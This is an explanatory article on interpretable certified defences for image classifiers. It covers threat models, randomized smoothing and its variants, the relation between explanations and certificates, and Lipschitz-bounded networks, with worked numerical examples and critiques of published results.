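# Interpretable defences for neural networks with provable robustness guarantees

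## What a robustness certificate proves and why explanations are wanted too

An image classifier uses an image's pixel values to score each class on a fixed list, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Deep neural networks do this accurately on ordinary photographs, but small, deliberate changes to the pixels can usually change a network's answer, often without a person noticing any difference. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. An interpretable certified defence is a classifier that provides both a mathematical proof that no change of a stated kind can alter its answer for a given image and an explanation of its decision that a person can follow. In some designs one part of the model supplies both, while in others the proof and the explanation are largely unrelated.

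Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on one family of certified networks, trace the discovery of adversarial examples to two groups working independently. Biggio and colleagues evaded support vector machines (an older type of classifier) and neural networks by treating the search for a harmful change as a minimisation problem. Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". As a preliminary explanation, they suggested that each operation in a network can magnify a change in its input, and the bounds they computed on that magnification were very large. Finding a harmful change takes little computation, but random noise rarely produces one unless it is strong. A classifier can therefore do well on thousands of noisy test images and still fail when someone deliberately searches for a harmful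 change.

### Which changes a guarantee covers

A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the set of input changes it covers, called the threat model. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified methods, gives the usual form. Pixel values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker knows the network completely, including its weights, and may submit any image x whose distance from the original image x₀ is less than a chosen ε.

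Distance here means a norm of the difference between the two images, and three norms are common. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. For an "image" of two values, the permitted regions around x₀ are a diamond, a circle and a square respectively.

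An ℓ2 radius that looks large may guarantee only a small ℓ∞ radius. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, produces a change of ℓ∞ size 1/255, or about 0.004. But the image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so the ℓ2 size of the same change is √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is roughly enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, ten by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. A guarantee of that size covers changing a single value from 0 to 255, but not changing every value by one step. In general, an ℓ2 radius r on an image with n values guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√n, which is about two thirds of one step for this image when r = 1.0.

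The norm only approximates "a change that ought not to matter". For small images, researchers often use an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 and assume that no change within it can alter what a person sees. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) disputes this with examples from CIFAR-100, a dataset of 32-by-32 images in a hundred classes. After an attack within the bound, people took a house for a road and a sea for a mountain. Two images cannot establish how often this happens, but they show that some of a classifier's apparent failures may be caused by changes to the picture's content.

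Physical attacks need a different threat model. Somebody who tampers with a road sign uses stickers or paint, as *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) points out, and so can alter only the part of the image that the object occupies. In a patch attack the attacker may change the pixels inside one confined region and nothing outside it, but may set them to any values at all. *CertMask* (2025) writes the result as

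x′ = r ⊙ z + (1 − r) ⊙ x,

where r is a mask equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, z is whatever content the attacker likes, and ⊙ multiplies value by value. The defender knows the size of the rectangle but neither its position nor its content. Measured in norms such a change is enormous: a patch of 32 by 32 pixels that goes from black to white has an ℓ2 length of about 55. No practical norm certificate reaches that far, and a patch certificate in turn gives no protection against faint noise spread over the whole image.

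### Why researchers turned to proofs

The earliest defences were empirical, meaning that their designers tested them against known attacks and reported how many images the network still classified correctly. The most durable of these is adversarial training, which searches for adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. The search is only approximate, so it may miss a more damaging change to an image. As Cohen and colleagues note, researchers can report only that a particular attack found no adversarial example for a given prediction.

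*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that failed attacks can be weak evidence of robustness. It examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that had no proofs but claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Standard attacks follow the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the direction and rate at which a change would raise the network's error. Seven of the nine defences relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker, because they included a step with no derivative, added randomness at test time, or chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Standard attacks therefore failed to find adversarial examples that still existed.

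Athalye and colleagues ran the network as normal but, when computing the gradient, substituted a smooth approximation for any step that had no usable derivative. They averaged the gradient over many draws when the defence was random. With these fairly simple techniques and others like them, they defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly, under the threat models that the defences' designers had chosen. Adversarial training held up better, and one version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR images at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.031.

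Athalye and colleagues also point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to rule out every method, including those nobody has invented yet. Testing a finite list of attacks can't do this, but a proof about every input in the threat model can, because it holds regardless of how the attacker finds the input.

### Radius, verification and certified accuracy

Such a proof works with margins. If the network correctly classifies x₀ as y, its margin over a rival class y′ is the score for y minus the score for y′. When the minimum margin over all inputs x the attacker may submit is above zero for every rival, the network classifies all those inputs as y. Li and colleagues formulate verification as this optimisation problem, and most methods differ in how they solve it or put a safe lower bound on the minimum.

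Brau and colleagues distinguish verification from certification, though many authors say "certify" for both. Verification takes an image and a fixed radius ε and tries to establish that the network's answer stays the same everywhere within that radius, while certification takes only the image and returns a radius within which the answer holds. A perfect verifier could also produce a radius by binary search, trying 1.0, then 0.5 if that fails or a larger value if it succeeds, and so on, but each step would require a full verification run.

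A complete method verifies every image that has no adversarial example, but it is slow. For networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, complete verification is NP-complete, and the known algorithms can take time exponential in the size of the network. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues put the practical limit at about 100,000 activations. Incomplete methods are faster because they compute only a lower bound on the margin, but they sometimes fail to certify a safe image. A deterministic incomplete method never certifies an unsafe image, while a probabilistic one may do so with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%.

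A certified radius is usually shorter than the true distance to the nearest adversarial example, and the gap depends on both the proof method and the network. A network can resist every attack and still get a very small certified radius because the proof method is too loose.

Researchers summarise a model's results on a test set with two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share that it classifies correctly with a certificate of at least ε. Delattre and Cao (2025) call this certified robust accuracy in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*. One of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers has a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

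Together, certificates and attacks give lower and upper bounds on a model's robust accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly. A deterministic certificate covers 50 of these 80 at the chosen radius, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 20 of the remaining 30. The model's robust accuracy is then between 50% and 60%, and resolving the last ten images would take a better attack or a tighter proof.

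### A classifier with nothing hidden

For a linear classifier the whole calculation fits on a few lines. Take two input values and the score

s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5,

with a positive score meaning class A and a negative one class B. In the usual notation w = (3, 4) and b = −5. For the input x = (3, 1) the score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, so the answer is A.

The boundary between the classes is the line where the score is zero. Its distance from x is the score divided by the length of w, and since that length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, the distance is 8/5 = 1.6. No change with an ℓ2 length below 1.6 can alter the answer. The radius is exact, too. Moving from x against the direction of w for a distance of 1.6 leads to (2.04, −0.28), where the score is 6.12 − 1.12 − 5 = 0, and any step beyond that gives class B. Other norms give other radii and other nearest points:

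| Norm | Divide the score 8 by | Radius | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | the largest weight, 4 | 2 | (3, −1) |
| ℓ2 | the length of w, 5 | 1.6 | (2.04, −0.28) |
| ℓ∞ | the sum of the weights, 7 | 1.14 | (1.86, −0.14) |

The same vector w also explains the decision. Each unit of x₂ adds 4 to the score and each unit of x₁ adds 3, so the score is more sensitive to x₂. For this input, however, x₁ contributes more to the score, 9 compared with 4, because x₁ is larger than x₂. The nearest boundary point shows how the input would have to differ for the answer to change. The certificate and the explanation are both exact and come from the same vector, but this does not make the classifier robust. If the score had been 0.05, the certificate would have been just as exact, but the radius would have been only 0.01.

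In a deep network, the gradient at an input no longer provides both the explanation and the certificate. A ReLU network is linear in patches, each with its own gradient, and the gradient at x describes only the patch that contains x. Suppose a score depends on a single input x, equals 1 at x = 2 and has a slope of 0.5 there. Dividing score by slope, as in the linear case, suggests that the boundary is 2 units away. If the slope rises to 10 as soon as x falls below 1.9, the score actually reaches zero at 1.805, a distance of 0.195. A safe radius has to allow for the steepest slope anywhere within that radius, so 1/10 = 0.1 would be valid, if somewhat cautious. Certificates based on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change, use this idea. The certificate therefore depends on the network's behaviour across a region, but the gradient used as the explanation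 is still 0.5 because it describes the behaviour at x = 2.

### What counts as an explanation

In larger models, several kinds of explanation take the place of w. A saliency map is an image that shows how strongly each pixel influences a score, usually computed from the gradient. In the linear example, it would show the weights 3 and 4. A counterfactual explanation is an altered input to which the model gives a different answer, such as a point just past (2.04, −0.28). By that definition, an adversarial example is also a counterfactual. People want a counterfactual to show a change they can recognise, such as added whiskers, and adversarial examples are troubling because they show no such change.

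Other models build the explanation into the calculation. A prototype-based classifier compares its input with prototypes, which are stored examples or learned points, so its explanation takes the form "this looks like that". A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts, which are named properties such as "striped" or "has a beak", and then derives the class from them.

A set of pixels is sufficient if, when those pixels are held fixed, no permitted change to the others can change the answer. In the linear example, suppose that neither input can fall below −0.5. Then x₁ = 3 is sufficient, because the score is at least 9 − 2 − 5 = 2 for every permitted value of x₂. The value x₂ = 1 is not sufficient, because the score falls to −2.5 when x₁ = −0.5. Such an explanation is itself a guarantee, but it covers a different set of changes from a norm certificate.

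Any of these explanations can be faithful, plausible, both or neither. A faithful explanation matches what the model's calculation depends on, and a plausible one convinces its reader. If a network recognises dogs by the grass behind them, a saliency map that highlights the dog's face is plausible but unfaithful, while one that highlights the grass is faithful, even if it looks odd. People can judge plausibility at a glance, but establishing faithfulness requires either an experiment on the model, such as changing the parts the explanation marks as irrelevant and checking that the score stays the same, or a design in which the explanation is itself a step of the calculation.

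### Why one property does not replace the other

A certificate proves that a model's answer is stable, but Brau and colleagues note that it does not prove the answer is correct. If a model confidently misclassifies an image, a certificate guarantees the same wrong answer throughout the neighbourhood of that image. Certified accuracy accounts for correctness on a test set, where the labels are known, but new images after deployment have no labels.

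A certificate also does not show which features of the input determined the model's answer. Suppose a classifier of chest X-rays has learned that a label in the corner of the film identifies a hospital with many sick patients. The label is large and clear enough that faint noise does not erase it, so the model could have large certified radii while relying on it. Testing on images from the same hospitals would not expose the problem. A faithful explanation that highlighted the corner would give an auditor reason to cover the label and run the model again.

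Explanations are no substitute for proofs either, as a recent defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere shows. It feeds noisy copies of an image at several resolutions into a network and combines predictions from several of its layers. Adjusting the pixels of a blank image to raise the score for "cat" produces something cat-like. Robust models often have such readable gradients, so this looked like evidence that the defence was robust. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked it within an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. A standard suite of attacks left 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. They then replaced the rule for combining layers with a plain average, used gradients averaged over the defence's randomness to find adversarial examples for that version, and transferred them to the original, which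 reduced its accuracy to 11% and 14% respectively.

Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images per dataset, but the drop is far larger than the reported spread of two or three points. These figures come from a corrected version of the attack, after an earlier version had a bug that allowed changes ten times too large. The researchers conclude that interpretable gradients are not a reliable sign of robustness, even if many robust models have them.

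Robustness also matters for the explanation. If an imperceptible change to a picture turns "cat" into "dog", the explanation has to change too, so a person comparing two pictures that look identical gets incompatible explanations. The explanation can also change when the answer stays the same. Suppose the score for two inputs a and b is max(3a + b, a + 3b). The score is 4.03 at both (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), but the gradient is (3, 1) at the first point and (1, 3) at the second, so a saliency map would reverse the order of importance. A certificate for the answer therefore does not cover the explanation, whose stability needs a separate proof.

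The EU AI Act requires some interpretability and some robustness in systems that it classes as high-risk. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's text of the Act, requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret a system's output. *Article 15*, as worded before the amendments of July 2026, requires robustness and, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples, but does not require a proof of robustness. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

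## Randomized smoothing

A certificate for a deep network has to account for the steepest slope anywhere near the image, which nobody can compute for a large network. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by building a second classifier, called the smoothed classifier, on top of the network, which is called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the network on every copy and returns the class with the most votes. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions largely overlap and the votes cannot change much. Other researchers had already proved guarantees for this procedure, but Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius around the image within which the votes alone can guarantee the same answer.

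### From votes to a radius

The noise is Gaussian. Every pixel value in every copy receives its own random amount, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and σ is the same for all images. Let pA be the share of votes that the winning class would get from an unlimited supply of copies, and pB the share of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every change with an ℓ2 length below

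R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is (0.5/2) × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. The formula holds for networks of any size or design, so in 2019 smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on ImageNet, a dataset of full-size photographs in a thousand classes.

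For a deep network, pA and pB have no exact formula, so the certification algorithm estimates them by sampling:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute from this count a lower bound on pA that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the candidate with the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

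The second batch has to be new because the candidate class may have won the first partly by luck, and reusing those votes would inflate its estimated share. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for the candidate, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius about 0.63. With 900 votes out of 1,000, the share is the same, but the bound is looser and the radius falls to about 0.56.

The last step sets pB to 1 − pA, the largest share that any rival could have. This makes the certified radius smaller than necessary when the losing votes are spread over many classes. If the winner has 60% and its closest rival only 10%, the full formula gives 0.77σ but the algorithm returns 0.25σ. The algorithm also gives no certificate to a class that wins with 45%.

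The 0.1% chance of error comes only from the noise, which the defender samples, so it holds for each image separately, including one chosen by an attacker.

### Why the worst base classifier has a flat boundary

The formula comes from a worst-case argument, shown here for two classes, A and B, and a fixed change δ. The defender knows only that the base classifier answers A for a share pA of the noisy copies of x, and needs A's share to stay above one half for noisy copies of x + δ. The worst case is the classifier that has the same share pA at x but answers A least often around x + δ. If that classifier still answers A more than half the time around x + δ, so does every other classifier with the share pA at x.

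An adversary designing this classifier would need the regions labelled A to contain a share pA of the original cloud, and would want them to contain as little as possible of the moved cloud. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, the adversary does best by adding points in increasing order of the moved cloud's density relative to the original's, until the regions contain a share pA. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the region labelled A is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

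After that the problem has only one dimension. The flat boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x, which is 0.64 in the example. When the cloud moves towards it by a distance ‖δ‖, the share of votes for A becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. A move of 0.5 leaves A with 61% of the votes, a move of 0.64 leaves exactly half, and a move of 0.7 leaves 45%, so B wins. Since the half-space is itself a possible base classifier, no proof that uses only the vote shares can give a larger radius. A real network has a more complicated boundary, and its nearest adversarial example may be much further away.

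The linear classifier s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 is an example of the worst case that the radius formula assumes, so the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. The point (3, 1) lies 1.6 from the boundary. With σ = 1, a fraction Φ(1.6) = 0.945 of the noisy copies falls on class A's side, and the formula gives a radius of 1.6. With σ = 0.5, the fraction rises to 0.9993, but the radius is still 1.6. Smoothing a linear classifier changes neither its predictions nor the exact radius.

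### What the votes cost

Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius, because a small share of further copies might still disagree. If all n copies agree, the lower bound on pA at a failure probability of α is α^(1/n). For 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, this bound is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. No image can receive a larger radius with these settings, even if the network gives the same answer for every possible input. A radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ would take about 24 million.

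Each vote requires a complete run of the network, called a forward pass. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on a single graphics card. At that speed, certifying 50,000 images would take more than 1,500 hours.

Predicting a class without computing a radius takes much less computation. With 100 copies, the system took 0.15 seconds but abstained on 12% of the images because the two leading classes were too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. Near the edge of the certified region, the vote may be almost tied, so an attacker can make the system abstain repeatedly with a change shorter than R, even though such a change cannot make the smoothed classifier's true answer wrong.

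### How much noise to use

For a given vote share, doubling σ doubles the radius. But stronger noise also hides more of the picture, so the network makes more mistakes and its votes are less decisive. The original ImageNet results illustrate the exchange:

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Best σ | Ceiling (3.8σ) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 0.50 | 1.9 | 57% |
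| 2.0 | 19% | 0.50 | 1.9 | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 1.00 | 3.8 | 44% |

The row for radius 2.0 seems to contain a misprint, because the largest certifiable radius with σ = 0.50 and 100,000 votes is 1.9. The 19% probably belongs to σ = 1.00, for which the clean accuracy was 44%. Cohen and colleagues certified a sample of 500 images, so each percentage has a standard error of about two points.

The base classifier in these experiments was trained on images with the same level of noise. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) compared smoothed ImageNet classifiers at σ = 0.5 and found 56.5% accuracy with such training and 0.4% without it. The theorem holds in both cases, but without noise training the smoothed classifier makes almost no correct predictions to certify.

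### Why ℓ∞ guarantees need so much noise

Gaussian smoothing particularly suits the ℓ2 norm. If only the vote shares are known, the changes it certifies form exactly an ℓ2 ball of radius R. As with any ℓ2 certificate, the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is only R/√d for an image with d values. The usual ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 therefore requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 for a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values, and 12.2 for a 224 × 224 colour image. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying a radius of 12.2 requires a σ of about 3.2. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, noise that strong would make the image unrecognisable.

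Higher resolution partly offsets the shrinking of the ℓ∞ radius. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. Averaging four-by-four blocks of pixels, for instance, reduces the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter. If σ could always grow in proportion to the width of the image, the ℓ∞ radius would not shrink. In practice, ImageNet classifiers are already much less accurate at σ = 1.

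Cohen and colleagues also suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. For ℓ∞, however, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) showed in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any noise that guarantees robustness for every base classifier must have a variance that grows in proportion to the input dimension d for nearly every pixel. Kumar and colleagues found a similar limit in the same year for noise drawn independently for each pixel. Both results concern proofs that treat the network as a black box, so a method that examines the network's weights can avoid these limits.

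### Better base classifiers

The theorem holds for any base classifier, so researchers can raise certified accuracy by finding one whose predictions are more consistent under noise. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) did this with adversarial training in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. At each training step, they searched for a change to the image that worsened the smoothed classifier's prediction, added noise to the altered image and trained the network to classify the noisy copies correctly.

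The search has to target the average of the network's predictions. An attacker who instead maximises the average error of the individual copies can raise it a great deal by lowering the correct class's probability on one copy from 0.01 to 0.0001. This barely changes the average probability, and that copy was already voting for the wrong class. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network, without noise in the search, also gave noticeably worse certificates.

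The training provides no robustness guarantee, so Salman and colleagues then certified the network with the same voting algorithm as before. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5, and to 63% with additional training data.

Another approach, denoised smoothing, leaves an ordinary classifier unchanged and uses a second network to remove the noise from each copy before classification. The two networks together count as the base classifier, so the guarantee still holds. Carlini and colleagues introduced diffusion models as denoisers for this method in 2022. A diffusion model generates images by removing Gaussian noise step by step, so it has already learned the task that smoothing requires, and a single step is enough.

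Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured this method with 10,000 votes per image. With σ = 0.5 and off-the-shelf networks, it certified 52.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1.0, compared with 37% for the original method. The improvement requires much larger models. The denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier 305 million, and both run for every vote. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the method certified 57.0% at radius 0.5, less than the 63% that Salman and colleagues had reached with additional data.

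A single σ still has to serve all images, although the best level differs greatly between images. If σ is chosen separately for each image, a change to the image might also change σ, and the theorem only covers votes taken at the same noise level. Sun and colleagues solve this by certifying the choice of σ as well. One smoothed classifier selects σ from a short list and returns a radius within which its selection cannot change. A second smoothed classifier then votes at the selected level and returns a radius for the class. The smaller of the two radii is valid for the whole system. Each stage is allotted half of the permitted failure probability, so the total remains 0.1%.

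All the classifiers in the following ImageNet comparison use diffusion denoising. Multiscale is an earlier method that also varies σ. The radius-0 column gives the share of images that a classifier classifies correctly with a certificate of any radius.

| Certified accuracy (%) at radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
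| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Dual smoothing beats Multiscale at the middle radii. It also certifies some images at radius 2.0, where a fixed σ of 0.5 certifies none because its ceiling with 10,000 votes is 1.6. But the fixed σ does slightly better at every radius up to 1.5, even though Sun and colleagues gave only their own classifier extra training. Results on CIFAR-10 are similar. At radius 0.5, dual smoothing certifies 45.3% of images, compared with 49.5% for a fixed σ of 0.5. The advantage of dual smoothing is that one system covers both small and large radii, though it takes 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 14.1.

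### Certifying with fewer forward passes

Some methods need fewer votes but leave the proof unchanged. Voráček's 2024 method uses a confidence interval that remains valid whenever sampling stops, so the system can stop as soon as further votes would add little. Lin and colleagues timed it at 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 123.5 seconds for the standard algorithm, and certified accuracy was almost the same. Two methods from 2026 avoid voting at deployment, which changes what the certificate means.

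In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network to predict the result of the vote from the clean image. They first run the real vote, with 10,000 noisy copies, for every training image and use the vote shares as training targets. The trained network then predicts the winning class's share, q, in a single forward pass. This prediction may be too high, so they compare predictions with real votes on a separate set of images and choose an offset that covers the error on most of them. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − offset). On CIFAR-10, the preparation takes about 500 million forward passes, so the method saves computation overall only after certifying some 50,000 images.

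*RRISE* still provides a guarantee, but a weaker one than the standard algorithm's. The standard algorithm's failure probability applies to any given image, whereas that of *RRISE* is an average over images from the same source as the calibration set, which an attacker's image is not. The certified radius also applies to the smoothed classifier, while the deployed system uses the prediction network, which has been shown to agree with the smoothed classifier only on the original image. If someone alters that image within the radius, the smoothed classifier's output would stay the same, but the prediction network might still misclassify the image.

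The certificates also depend on the permitted failure rate. In the main experiments, Park and colleagues set it at 25% for both their own method and the voting algorithm. *RRISE* certified 70.3% of CIFAR-10 images with some positive radius, compared with 70.9% for real votes. At a 5% failure rate on CIFAR-100, the offset rises to 0.57. The predicted share cannot exceed 1, so the bound never exceeds 0.43 and no image can receive a certificate. Park and colleagues nevertheless report the same certified accuracy, 33.9%, at every failure rate, which contradicts their definition of the measure.

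Laplace-bridged smoothing, the method of Lin and colleagues, replaces the vote with a calculation. It runs the network once, measures how strongly each internal feature responds to each pixel, and treats the network as linear around the image. It then uses the spread of the noise in the pixels to approximate the spread of the class scores. It approximates the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. Finally, it draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, which takes little computation, counts how often the leading class wins, and puts the result into the usual radius formula. On ImageNet this takes 10.8 seconds instead of 123.5, and on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, one CIFAR-10 model needs 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

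Lin and colleagues state that the formal guarantee carries over, but their argument is incomplete. They bound the error of the Dirichlet step for small spreads but do not account for it in the radius. The linear approximation also requires small noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image typically has an ℓ2 length of 28, far longer than any certified change. Drawing more Dirichlet samples gives a more precise estimate of the substitute's vote but does not reduce the difference between that vote and the network's real vote.

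Their own results suggest that the two differ widely. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, real voting at σ = 0.5 gives an accuracy of 8.4%, which is no better than guessing. With the substitute, accuracy is 85.4%, and 75.2% of the images are reported as certified at radius 1.0, where real voting certifies none. The theorem requires the share of votes that noisy copies would actually produce, so the substitute's radii are better read as estimates than as proofs.

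### What a smoothed classifier explains

A smoothing certificate consists only of a vote count and a noise level. The losing votes may show which classes the network confuses under noise, but not which pixels cause the confusion.

The noisy copies can also be used to make a saliency map. In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues found that averaging a network's gradients over noisy copies of an image produces maps that are easy to interpret. Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, a map from their method, SmoothGrad, is the gradient of the network's average class score under noise, apart from sampling error. The certified classifier instead counts the class predicted for each copy as one vote, so even at the same noise level, the map and the certificate describe similar but different functions.

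Stein's lemma, which Salman and colleagues use, gives the gradient of a class's vote share as an average over all the noisy copies. Each copy that voted for the class contributes its noise pattern divided by σ², and the others contribute zero. One set of forward passes could then supply both the certificate and an explanation of the certified vote. The obstacle is sampling error. For a 224 × 224 colour image with σ = 0.5 and 90% of 100,000 votes for the winner, the theorem implies that the true gradient has a length of at most 0.35, but the error in the estimate has a length of about 2.3. Subtracting the winner's average share from each vote first reduces the error to 0.74, which is still about twice the maximum length of the true gradient. Salman and colleagues found that attacks using this estimate were weak and suspected that sampling error was the cause.

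Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether the gradients of a smoothed classifier look meaningful to people. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet images with added noise (σ = 0.5) and adjusted the pixels of each picture over 300 steps to raise the score of a chosen target class. At each step they averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the picture, and they limited the total change to an ℓ2 norm of 40. They compared the results with those from an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one.

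With the ordinary network, the pictures became grainy versions of the originals. With the other two, recognisable features of the target class appeared. Higher σ tended to produce a single coherent object, while lower σ tended to produce scattered fragments. When Kaur and colleagues started from blurry random images instead, the smoothed classifier produced pictures that resembled the class but often lacked an overall structure. For example, several solar dishes might overlap.

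The evidence is the pictures themselves. Kaur and colleagues did not have a group of people rate them or measure resemblance numerically. They also raised the average of the network's raw scores instead of the smoothed classifier's own score, because the pictures looked more convincing that way. They did not test an ordinary network with gradients averaged over noise, so it is unclear whether the averaging or the training on noisy images made the difference. A change of length 40 is about twenty times the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify at this noise level. The pictures show what the network associates with a class, but they give little insight into why it gave its original answer and do not show the nearest change that would alter it.

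Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have readable gradients and found that they withstood attacks better. Their evidence is empirical, and a later defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, had readable gradients but still failed against a stronger attack. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proposes that robust models have readable gradients because those gradients lie close to the directions in which real images vary. Such a gradient would look like a plausible change to the image whatever the certified radius.

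## Networks with bounded sensitivity: LipNeXt

Randomized smoothing works with any network, but each certificate takes thousands of forward passes. A Lipschitz-bounded network needs only one, because its design limits how fast its scores can change as the input changes. For years such networks were small and did poorly on ImageNet. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled the approach to two billion parameters.

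### From a slope limit to a radius

The Lipschitz constant of a network f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of images x and x′. Here f(x) is the list of class scores and both lengths are ℓ2 norms. If L = 1, changing the image by a length of 0.3 moves the list of scores by at most 0.3.

The certificate follows from asking how quickly a rival can catch up with the winner. Suppose that a change δ lowers the winner's score by a and raises a rival's by b. The whole list moves by at most L‖δ‖, so a² + b² cannot exceed L²‖δ‖². Within that limit, the margin shrinks fastest when a and b are equal, at L‖δ‖/√2 each, which makes a total of √2·L‖δ‖. The answer therefore stays the same for every change shorter than

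R = margin / (√2·L).

With scores of 2.1 and 1.4 and L = 1, the margin is 0.7 and the radius is 0.7/1.41, or about 0.49. This covers 36/255 (about 0.14), the radius at which researchers usually compare Lipschitz-bounded networks, but not a radius of 1, which is common in work on smoothing.

A large margin guarantees little robustness if L is large or unknown. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin was 10.2 at the image and fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network (one with L at most 1) had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

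Multiplying all the scores by ten does not change the radius, because the margin and L both grow tenfold. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) explains that the limit on L still matters during training. The usual training loss depends on the absolute size of the scores, so a network with a tight limit learns different features from one with a loose limit. A lower L favours robustness over accuracy.

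### Why an ordinary network gets a useless bound

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, but an upper bound is easy to find by multiplying the constants of its layers. For example, if one layer magnifies changes by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together magnify them by at most 6. The constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1.

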